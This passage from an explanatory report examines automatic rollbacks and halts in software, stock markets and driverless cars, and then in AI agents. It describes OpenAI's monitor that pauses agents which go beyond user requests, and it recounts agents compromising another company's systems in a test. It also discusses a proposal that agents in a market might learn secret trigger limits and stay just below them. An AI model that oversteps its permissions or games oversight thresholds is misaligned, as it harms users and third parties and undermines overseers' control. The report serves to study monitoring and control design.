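Leaving children and people in distress out of the early steps protects them for a while, but the canary then provides no evidence about the harms most relevant to them, and they are first exposed at full release. It would be better to give them a late step of their own, with people reading the flagged conversations. Random assignment is also fairer than always starting in the same small country, whose residents would have to test every release.

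### Evidence from large software services

The most detailed figures come from Azure. Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' programs. It blocked 99.2% of the suspicious updates before they reached production, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct. Microsoft also reports no misses, meaning that no bad update caused a major outage. For the software that manages those machines, Gandalf evaluated more than 1,200 regional deployments. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. Microsoft reports that Gandalf caught 99.8% of these faults, but 37 caught out of 39 is about 95%.

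An alarm from Gandalf is therefore correct more than nine times out of ten, compared with only 15% of the time for the failed check in the chatbot example. With alarms this accurate, there is little reason to wait for a person before halting an update. In one case, a release manager wrongly overrode a halt after a team insisted that its update had not caused the faults. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and the team then found that the update was to blame.

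Gandalf is accurate partly because it checks whether faults appear on the machines that received an update, and discounts faults that were already occurring before the update. An AI company can make the same comparison. But the faults Gandalf looks for are crashes and failed requests, which are clearer signals than any an AI company has for harmful advice.

*Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 97% of the release pipelines for Meta's main type of service run without manual approval, up from 12% in 2018. About 5.4% of deployments fail, mostly at an early stage with little or no effect on users. Developers later reverse or patch 0.92% of completed deployments. If every failed deployment was a bad version, the automatic checks caught about six in seven of the known faults. About 44% of the pipelines on Meta's release tool deploy machine-learning models, so automatic rollouts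 of AI are already common. However, these checks mostly test whether the service is working.

Other companies give less detail:

- Google's canary program judges hundreds of thousands of changes a day. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, estimate that it has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages.
- Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*.
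- CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* says that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. It uses them for over 80% of its service releases.

All these figures come from companies describing their own tools, and none comes from a controlled trial. Google's team considered running one, in which the program would ignore a random subset of failures, but expected the results to be too noisy because the size of an outage depends on many other things. Davidovič and Beyer report that groups at Google that don't use the program have noticeably more serious incidents, but those groups may also be less careful in other ways. The evidence is still good enough to conclude that automatic rollback works for crashes, errors and delays, but there is no comparable evidence for harmful content.

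Google's program has two features that would be dangerous if an AI company copied them. It compares the canary with the control in relative terms, which Davidovič and Beyer say works extremely poorly when a measurement is normally close to zero, as the rate of harmful answers should be. If the control has no harmful answers, a single one in the canary is an infinite increase. The program also learns what is normal from past results, but a safety limit should never loosen because of repeated failures. If a team keeps retrying a failing release, the program eventually treats the failure as normal and stops reporting it.

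### How a rollback can fail

A rollback can return users to an older, less protected version of a model. A company can reduce this risk by keeping classifiers and lists of known attacks separate from the model, so that a rollback leaves the newer protections in place. It can also keep testing the old version against new attacks while it remains the fallback. Facebook puts many new features behind a switch, so engineers can turn one off without rolling back everything else.

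Some manufacturers deliberately rule out rollback. *Designing Irreversible Security Release at Hyper-Scale* (Anbumani, 2026) describes hardware that refuses older versions of its built-in software, so the only remedy for a bad update is a newer one. This protects against attackers reinstalling a version with a known security hole, but it makes testing before release much more important.

Another danger is that the software switches back and forth between versions. Suppose the new chatbot exceeds its limit for harmful answers and the software restores the old one. The rate of harmful answers falls, so a rule based only on the current rate would bring the new version back and restart the cycle. Each round exposes more people to the fault and changes the model partway through conversations. The software should therefore keep a rejected version off until someone has found the cause. If the old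 version then exceeds its limit too, the software should page a person instead of returning to the new version and, for grave harms, stop the service.

The third problem is that an old version may not be able to handle what the new one left behind. In 2012 this kind of mismatch made a disaster worse at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, described what happened in an order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

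According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was preparing its order router for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. From 27 July, it installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed the last of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The staged installation did not reveal the mistake because no orders used the new code until the programme began.

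The new code reused a flag, a marker on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without registering that it had finished.

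Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had Power Peg, so flagged orders began triggering it there as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC doesn't say how much of the loss came from removing the code.

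People decided on this reversal, but software that restored the old code after any surge of wrong orders would have made the same mistake, because the old code was harmless only as long as no order carried the flag. The right response was to disconnect the router from the market, and the SEC faulted Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to do that. The router also had no automatic halt. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but that limit was not connected to the software sending the orders. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some trading strategies that exceeded their loss limits.

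A chatbot company could repeat the error if it restored an old model after rebuilding its tools and instructions around the new one. If nobody has tested the old model with the rebuilt tools and instructions, stopping the affected feature is safer than rolling back.

### Keeping rollback possible

Amazon's engineers try to avoid choices that are hard to reverse, which they call one-way doors. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* says that the most common obstacle to rolling back is a change in how programs store or exchange data. Suppose the chatbot's new version saves its notes about each user in a new format. After a day, thousands of users have notes that the old version can't read. A rollback would break their accounts or lose the contents of the notes, which might include a warning that the user is a child.

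Amazon solves this by making the change in two releases. The first can read both formats but still writes the old one. Once it is on every server, and usually after a few days' wait, the second release starts writing the new format. If the second release fails, Amazon can go back to the first, which can read both formats. It can't go back any further, because earlier versions can't read the new format. Knight's missed server is a good reason to check every machine between the two releases, as Amazon does.

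Amazon also rehearses rollbacks. Engineers install a change on about half of a set of test servers, then on all of them, and then roll it back, with simulated traffic running throughout. The test servers have to resemble the production servers. One of Amazon's test environments had only one server per service, so the old and new versions never ran side by side and the test missed faults that appeared in production.

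A rollback still can't undo an agent's past actions, such as an email it has sent, so those need approval or a delay beforehand.

Keeping the old version ready also costs money. Meta considers a second fleet too expensive for its largest services, one of which runs on more than 500,000 machines and gets a new release every three hours, so it updates machines in place, a few at a time, and checks each batch. An AI company faces a similar choice with scarce chips, because a model that isn't already loaded can't take over within minutes. The company could keep enough capacity for the old version until the slow checks finish, or accept that the fallback will serve fewer people.

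Someone also needs the authority to roll back a deployment. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* examined published safety frameworks and related documents from AI developers and found that they name someone who may expand a model's deployment, but nobody who may reduce it. Companies may have such a person without saying so. If they don't, an engineer who gets an alarm overnight may have a working rollback but no permission to use it, which is a good reason to set a rule in advance that triggers the rollback automatically.

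## Automatic halts observed on stock exchanges, in driverless cars and in AI agents

A rollback needs a safe earlier version. Where none exists, software has to stop the activity, and someone has to decide when it may resume. Stock exchanges have halted trading this way for decades, driverless cars stop themselves in traffic, and OpenAI has halted AI agents mid-task since September 2026. In several of the worst cases, the problems arose after the first stop.

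### How a software circuit breaker restarts

Programmers took the idea of a circuit breaker from household wiring. Michael Nygard's *Release It!* (2007), a book on building reliable software, popularised a version that sits between two programs and watches the calls from one to the other. It has three states:

- **Closed.** Calls go through, as current does in a closed electrical circuit, and the breaker counts failures.
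- **Open.** After too many failures, the breaker refuses every call for a set time, perhaps 30 seconds.
- **Half-open.** When the time is up, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens again.

A circuit breaker cuts off a failing service, waits, and restores it if a few trial calls succeed. This works well for an overloaded server because the pause gives the server time to clear its queue. A pause doesn't fix a flaw in a model's safeguards, so only the trial calls can keep a flawed model out of service, and a few calls are a weak test. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers 3% of the time and may return to service after 20 harmless trial answers. It will pass 54% of the time ($0.97^{20}$), so the breaker will usually restore it on the first or second attempt. Requiring 145 harmless answers in a row cuts the chance of passing to 1.2%, but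 if the breaker tries again every hour, the chatbot still has a one in four chance of returning within a day.

A careless restart therefore removes most of the benefit of a well-designed trigger. After a safety halt, the trial calls should replay earlier prompts without showing the answers to users, and the software should alert a person after one or two failed attempts.

An automatic restart is easier to justify if it relies on better evidence than the halt did. For example, in higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's internal activity. If the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the software stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the software blocks the answer. Otherwise, it resumes sending the text, and the user has lost only the time the check took.

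### Timed halts on stock exchanges

After the crash of October 1987, the SEC and the three main US stock exchanges agreed to halt trading during steep falls. *Critical Market Crashes*, a review from 2003, gives the arguments for and against these halts. A halt lets brokers reach their clients, take new instructions and collect more margin, the money that clients put up as security. It also shows that a market can absorb only a limited amount of one-sided selling. But it keeps people who want to sell from doing so, and prices can't adjust while nobody trades.

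According to the review, circuit breakers probably don't prevent crashes, because large losses tend to build up over several days. It also cites 1987, when France, Switzerland and Israel had strict breakers and still suffered some of the largest losses. That comparison is weak evidence, since a country with an unstable market has more reason to adopt a strict breaker.

The current US rule depends on how far the S&P 500, an index of large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% does so again. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day. The halt is automatic, and so is the restart once the set time has passed.

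*The 'COVID' Crash of the 2020 U.S. Stock Market* (2021) records that the 7% halt took effect on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. On the first three days it began within about five minutes of the opening, and the index closed below the level that had triggered it. The largest of these losses was 12%, on 16 March. On 18 March the index recovered to a loss of about 5%. The index never fell 13% during trading, so no day had more than one halt. The halts did not end the crash, in which the index fell 33.9% between 19 February and 23 March.

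A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed these events and concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. That conclusion is uncertain because the group's members administer the rule or trade under it, and because nobody can know how the market would have behaved on those four days without the halts. A safer conclusion is that the breaker worked as designed and that trading resumed in an orderly way each time.

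There is better evidence that a much shorter halt helped. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated selling drove US share prices down within minutes. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds in a futures contract, a bet on the future level of the S&P 500. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, selling pressure eased during the pause, and prices steadied and then recovered once trading resumed. This is a single case, and prices might have recovered anyway. Still, no human could have judged the situation in five seconds, and the pause cost traders almost nothing.

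#### China's four-day breaker

China's automatic trading halt took effect on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from the previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, trading stopped for the day. On the first afternoon the index fell 5%, and within minutes of the restart the fall reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the index fell 5% in the first 15 minutes and the fall reached 7% almost as soon as trading resumed, so the exchanges closed before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

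The China Securities Regulatory Commission said that the circuit breaker, though not the main cause of the falls, had made them worse because some investors sold early as the index neared a limit. The small gap between the two limits was probably the worst part of the design. In the United States, the market can fall another six percentage points after the first halt before a second, which also lasts 15 minutes. In China, a fall of another two points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had good reason to do so at once.

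An AI company could make the same mistake with an error budget. If an empty budget triggers a long shutdown, and software restores a chatbot while the budget is nearly empty, one or two harmful answers will trigger that shutdown.

#### Do traders rush to beat a halt?

Economists call this rush the magnet effect, because the limit seems to attract the price. Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) set out the theory that traders who expect a halt trade earlier, which moves the price towards the limit and makes the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, gets a similar result from a model in which more optimistic investors borrow to buy shares. Nobody can reduce a position during a halt, so the borrowers have to sell before it starts, to buyers who think the shares are worth less. In the model, a circuit breaker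 narrows daily price swings but raises volatility, and it makes the market more likely to reach the limit once it gets close.

The effect is hard to measure. A price that is 6% down has usually been falling fast for some other reason, and would often have gone on falling without any limit. Researchers therefore have to estimate how prices would have moved anyway, and their results differ:

- Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, used price changes over five-minute periods on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where no share could move more than 7% in a day. Prices sped up clearly as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak.
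- Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004), in *Trading strategies during circuit breakers and extreme market movements*, examined New York trading in October 1997, when a half-hour halt was followed by an early close. They found signs that traders hurried to finish before the market shut.
- Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the magnet effect of price limits*, found no such rush in Spain. A Spanish share that reaches its limit goes into an auction for a few minutes and then trades again.
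- Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, compared shares on the US exchange Nasdaq with and without pauses. Traders did change their behaviour in anticipation of a pause. Pauses interrupted price trends and helped prices take in new information, but volatility was higher afterwards, so there was no cooling-off.

The length of the stop may explain part of the disagreement. Traders have the most reason to hurry when a limit can shut them out for the rest of the day, as in China and in New York in 1997, and the least when they lose only a few minutes, as in Spain. Taiwan fits only partly, because fear of being trapped should matter most when prices are falling. This explanation is plausible but not established, since there are so few markets to compare and their rules differ in many other ways. It supports using short halts at the first limit and leaving a wide gap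 between that limit and the one that triggers a long halt.

Halts can also interfere with each other. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to a research note by SEC staff. Traders value a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds. When some of those shares were halted or not yet open, traders had to guess what the fund was worth. The exchanges applied the rules for each pause correctly, but the rules didn't depend on how many other pauses were under way.

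### Driverless cars and the safe state

A driverless car, unlike a stock market, has to halt in a safe place. SAE J3016, the main engineering standard for automated driving, calls the goal a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. On a quiet street the car might reach this state by braking in its lane, but on a motorway it might have to get to the hard shoulder first.

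#### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic, so the car set off again with the woman underneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet and reached more than 7 miles an hour before stopping again.

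These details come from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, commissioned by Cruise and published in January 2024 with an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision.

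The software pulled the car over automatically, under a rule that people had written in advance. The wider halt was a human decision, with California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspending Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and Cruise taking its remaining driverless cars off the road two days later.

Pulling over after a light collision is a sensible rule, because a car that blocks a lane can cause another crash. The rule failed because it relied on the car's own assessment of the collision just when that assessment was least reliable. Cruise's fix is also sensible, but it means some cars will now block traffic after minor collisions.

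AI agents present the same choice. Software can freeze an agent immediately, which may leave work such as a database conversion half finished, or let it clean up first, which gives a system that has just failed a check time to take more actions. Letting the agent clean up may be fine if the suspected fault is a harmless mistake in the task. If the agent seems to be acting against its instructions, outside software should freeze it and do the cleanup from a fixed list of steps, such as closing connections and restoring the last saved copy.

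#### Waymo, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, stopped at junctions and in nearby streets. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go on. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo's staff then suspended the service and brought the cars back to their depots in groups.

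An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and 20 workers take 30 seconds over each request. The workers can answer 2,400 requests an hour, three times as many as they get. Then the lights go out, and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. With no waiting, the fleet would send 4,800 requests an hour, twice as many as the workers can answer. Each car therefore gets three answers an hour instead of six and waits ten minutes for every ten it drives, so half the fleet is stationary at any moment.

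It was reasonable for each car to wait, but the rule depended on cars running into trouble separately, and the power cut gave many of them the same trouble at once. Waymo said it had introduced these confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It decided to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could wait less before proceeding. This reduces the backlog, but it also removes some of the checks that the company once thought necessary, and Waymo's account includes no figures on how safe the cars are without them.

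An AI company that sends every halted task to a person faces the same risk, because a new attack or a faulty update could halt thousands of tasks within an hour. The company should plan its review staff for such a day and decide beforehand which tasks can wait.

### OpenAI's monitor for agents

OpenAI built its production monitor for GPT-6 Astra after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents other than Astra compromised another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model this good at hacking could cause serious damage by going beyond its instructions, even without a malicious user. The company therefore wanted a way to catch the agent if its training failed to keep it within bounds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the monitoring covers all external use in which Astra works with tools, and that it requires significant computing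 power.

The monitor reads the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the conversation. It looks for signs that the agent is going beyond the user's request, for example by sending sensitive data somewhere without permission or deleting things the user wanted to keep. If it finds a potentially serious problem, it can automatically pause or end the conversation. People are involved only at the restart, and their role depends on the product.

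#### Who restarts the agent

In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user can sometimes review the problem and let the work continue. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to read the findings, compare them with what they wanted and look at the agent's recent changes. It advises them to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether it is safe to continue. The monitor stays on after a restart and can pause the task again. Some stopped chats, including those on mobile, can't be resumed and come without a detailed explanation.

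Over the API, the interface through which other companies' programs use the model, a stopped conversation ends for good, with no equivalent of a software breaker's half-open state. OpenAI's guide *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers not to retry the blocked work automatically. They should send no further actions from that conversation, keep their records and have the person responsible check what the agent has already changed. For some API requests, OpenAI can only send an alert.

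Leaving the restart to users makes sense for this kind of fault, because users know best whether the agent did what they wanted. It makes less sense when other people could be harmed. A user can forgive an agent for reorganising the user's own files but can't consent on behalf of a company whose server the agent has broken into. OpenAI's separate safeguards against misuse have to cover such cases. The arrangement is different within OpenAI, where *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automatic checks meant to let responders step in before an incident grows.

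The monitor runs alongside the agent without holding each action for approval. This keeps the agent fast, but a harmful action may be complete before the monitor reacts, and OpenAI warns that stopping a request does not undo completed actions. A notice that OpenAI has registered a block does not confirm that the agent has stopped, so developers have to check their own systems. OpenAI therefore advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions.

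Codex also has an Auto-review mode, in which a second agent checks any action that would take the first agent outside its permitted area, and approves or refuses it before it runs. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that sessions in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often than when users approve actions by hand, and that the second agent still catches many of the actions people would want stopped. It may miss a fair number of others, but manual approval is also imperfect, because people who face constant requests miss things.

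#### Work stopped by mistake

OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor will stop some legitimate work. *Path to Astra* says this can include long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity, and promises further adjustments to reduce these stops. The guides for users and developers add that a pause does not show that the agent did anything wrong. None of the three documents says how often legitimate work is stopped.

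There is some evidence of false alarms from an older OpenAI safeguard, which moved suspicious requests in Codex to a model with weaker hacking skills. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a programmer's blog post, points to dozens of complaints from developers whose ordinary work had triggered it. Repeated flags could move all of a user's requests to the weaker model. The complaints show that pattern-matching on security topics flags legitimate programmers, but calculating an error rate would require knowing how many requests the classifier checked. This classifier also had a different job from the newer one.

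A rough calculation suggests what to expect from the Astra monitor. OpenAI replayed 50,319 coding tasks by its own staff and found more serious misbehaviour in 66 of them, or 0.13%, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In a similar replay, Astra drew about half as many flags, which would be about 7 in 10,000 tasks. Assume that the monitor catches 90% of these cases. For every million tasks, the results would be:

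| Share of sound tasks wrongly stopped | Correct stops | Wrong stops | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 1% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |

Most stops would be mistakes in both cases, but stopping can still be worthwhile. At the higher error rate, there are about 16 wrong stops for each correct one, so a correct stop must prevent more than 16 times the loss that a wrong one causes. If half the harmful actions finish before the monitor reacts, that threshold doubles to 32 times. In Codex, a wrong stop may take the user five minutes of reading, and deleting a database easily does 32 times as much harm. Over the API, a wrong stop can lose a whole night's work, so the monitor needs to be more accurate there to be worth using.

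These inputs are unreliable. Automatic labelling produced the flags, OpenAI cautions that tasks from its own staff are not a direct measure of safety elsewhere, and the assumed error rates are made up. But misbehaviour is rare enough that any plausible monitor will stop a lot of sound work. OpenAI could give an estimate of how much by publishing the share of paused tasks that users go on to approve, though this would be imperfect because some users will approve without looking.

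### Tiered breakers for markets of AI agents

OpenAI's monitor checks one conversation at a time. Agents that each look harmless alone could cause trouble together, much as ordinary sell orders can add up to a crash. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes breakers for this case. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, think that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a network of specialised agents that buy and sell each other's services. They want these agents to trade in a controlled market with several layers of protection, including automatic halts.

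The breakers would watch the market as a whole. Possible triggers include a jump in the number of transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of the computing power, and agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. The responses go up in steps, and most of them have some precedent outside a market of agents:

| Proposed response | What has been tried |
|---|---|
| Charge fast-moving agents more per transaction, or limit their requests | Request limits are ordinary on web services |
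| Quarantine particular agents and cap their resources | OpenAI's monitor stops single conversations |
| Switch off risky functions, such as tools with which agents modify themselves | Software companies routinely switch off single features |
| Pause all non-essential activity in the market | Stock exchanges do this, with people and trading programs |
| Restart once someone has identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it | US exchanges restart by the clock, and OpenAI leaves it to some users |

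The combination remains a proposal. Tomašev and colleagues say many of their measures still need practical development, and that early work on rules for supervising agents while they run has begun to explore the breakers. They also say their framework is meant for a future network of agents, not today's.

The steps are the design's best feature. A small charge on a fast-moving agent does little harm if the alarm is false, so the market can apply it on weak evidence and keep the full pause for strong evidence. The restart condition is also better suited to safety than a timer. But it could keep a market closed for a long time if nobody can work out what happened, and people who depend on the market would press for an early reopening.

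Stopping an agent is harder if it has delegated parts of its task to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues want the market to track all delegated work so that a halt reaches every part of it. Otherwise the agent in charge could be frozen while its helpers carried on. They also want a safe way to resume if the halt was a mistake. Both are difficult when agents create further agents. OpenAI's warning that an agent may keep running after a block is registered applies even to a single agent.

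They also expect capable agents to learn where a fixed limit lies and keep their activity just below it. They propose varying the triggers and keeping them secret from the agents, as auditors do with their checks. This might also weaken the magnet effect, since nobody can rush to act before a limit is reached without knowing where it is. But secrecy also prevents owners from planning for halts and outsiders from checking whether the operator is applying the rules fairly. A reasonable compromise is to publish what each step does and how the market restarts, and to show the exact triggers only to independent overseers.

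Copies of one model might produce a stronger magnet effect than human traders do, because they would tend to interpret the same signs in the same way and rush to act at the same moment. This can't be tested on an existing market, because none consists of traders that are copies of one model.

Halting only "non-essential activity" would also take a lot of preparation. Someone has to decide in advance which agents may continue, and an agent that orders hospital supplies may rely on a dozen others that look unimportant. The operator would need to trace those links before the first halt and define a safe stopping point for each kind of task.

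Reopening a market of AI agents after a halt would need its own plan, because thousands of agents would have requests waiting. If they all acted in the first second, the surge could trigger another halt. Stock exchanges deal with this by collecting the waiting orders and finding the single price at which the most orders can be matched. Agents that book flights, edit files and hire each other have no such price, so their market would have to let them back a few at a time.

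## What studies of alert fatigue show

Many of the safeguards described so far have software alert a person when the evidence is doubtful. They depend on that person taking the hundredth alert as seriously as the first. Alert fatigue is the tendency of people who receive many false alarms to ignore alarms or switch them off. Hospitals, laboratories and computer-security teams have produced evidence about it, but much of that evidence only counts alarms, because it is harder to measure how much attention people pay to them.

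### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every bedside monitor alarm in five San Francisco intensive-care units during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

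Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% false. One patient, whose heartbeat signal was weak in six of the seven sensor readings, caused 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too.

| Alarm | Number checked | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and stops pumping) | 158 | 32% |
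| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast, possibly dangerous rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (needs no treatment) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

A true alarm may also need no action. Of the 168 true ventricular tachycardia alarms, only 12 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. These counts exclude one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself.

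Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. The evidence linking alarm fatigue to harm comes largely from investigations of individual deaths. In one case that became public in 2010, several low heart-rate alarms went off before a patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that nobody has established how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue, and that researchers don't agree on how to measure fatigue.

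### Drug warnings that doctors override

Prescribing software may warn doctors of an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the warnings. Experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of these overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate was at least 63% for allergy warnings and ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction warnings. A high override rate can therefore result from tired doctors, useless warnings or both, although people often cite it as proof of fatigue.

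Some overrides are closer to acting on a warning than ignoring it. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in 2020. In about 60% of these overrides, the doctor's stated reason was a plan to monitor the patient or adjust the dose, as the warning recommended. The true share is probably lower, because a doctor in a hurry may give whichever reason is quickest. However, all five studies in the review by Poly and colleagues that looked at harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more of it.

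An AI company that counts how often its staff dismiss alarms will have the same problem interpreting the count. It should review a sample of the dismissals before deciding whether to retrain the staff or fix the monitor.

### Experiments that vary the false-alarm rate

For *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (2014), Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek had 56 students do arithmetic while watching the quality control of a simulated chemical plant. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were real, depending on the group, and the students knew the percentage for their group. By the second half of the experiment, students in the 10% group answered only about 16% of alarms, while those in the 70% and 90% groups answered nearly all of them. Of the 35 students in groups where half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 ignored more than 90% of all their alarms.

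Ignoring alarms was sensible under these rules. The students couldn't tell real alarms from false ones, and the penalty for missing a fault was the same as for making a needless correction. Groups whose alarms were mostly false also got more arithmetic done. Apparent fatigue may therefore be a reasonable response to an unreliable alarm, in which case training people to concentrate harder won't help much.

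In a second experiment, another 80 students could check whether an alarm was real, which took about eight seconds. Nobody ignored nearly all the alarms any more. Students in the 10% group checked most alarms and made the right decision 98% of the time, compared with 82% in the 70% group, where people more often trusted an alarm without checking it. In the three groups with the fewest real alarms, checking reduced the amount of arithmetic students completed by about a fifth compared with their counterparts in the first experiment. When Manzey and colleagues made the check take 14 seconds, only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding another task affected the results, so checking may help less when people are busy.

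False alarms can also slow people down without making them ignore alerts. For a master's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden (2019) asked 51 people to sort security alerts into attacks and harmless events. For one group 50% of the alerts were false, and for the other 96%. The group with fewer false alerts worked 39% faster but caught about 90% of the attacks, while the other group caught nearly all of them. Roden suggests that seeing many harmless events teaches people what normal activity looks like. The result for the group with more false alerts is probably based on few attacks per person, and participants had to judge every alert, whereas tired staff at work can skip some. Both experiments were also far too short to show the effects of months of false alarms.

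#### Ignoring alarms and trusting silence

Trusting a monitor too much is a different error from ignoring its alarms. Researchers use "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for doing nothing because no alarm has sounded. Someone who relies too heavily on a monitor doesn't check for problems it missed.

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people checked the plant's "all clear" signals noticeably more often when misses lowered the share of correct ones from 98% to 93%. Manzey and colleagues saw no sign that false alarms affected trust in the absence of an alarm, but *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) did find such an effect. False alarms may therefore reduce trust both in alarms and in their absence, while misses mostly reduce trust in the absence of an alarm.

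Cutting false alarms makes people more willing to respond to alarms, but it does nothing about harm that the monitor never flags. Reading a random sample of unflagged answers can reveal that harm, but it adds to the workload that makes people less willing to respond.

### Security alerts and AI agents

Teams that guard computer networks get far more alerts than nurses do. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 at an American supercomputing centre with a security team of nine. The centre's software raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. At 24,000 a day, nine people sharing the alerts equally would have had 11 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, although from 2020 software handled some of them automatically. Only 0.01% of the alerts were related to a successful attack. Four of the 11 successful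 attacks in those years could not have been detected from the network alerts.

Of the alerts, 49% were correctly triggered by activity that had a legitimate explanation. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic report that security analysts told them most of their so-called false positives are of this kind. AI monitors will produce them too, for instance when a security researcher asks a chatbot to analyse malware. Preventing these alarms requires information about who is asking and why, because even a more accurate classifier would flag the request, which really is about malware.

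There is much less evidence about people who review the behaviour of AI systems. OpenAI runs a monitor on the coding agents its staff use, separate from its production monitor, and sends suspicious cases to people. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of runs, many of them set off by deliberate tests. People can read that many alerts carefully, but the count doesn't show how much the monitor missed.

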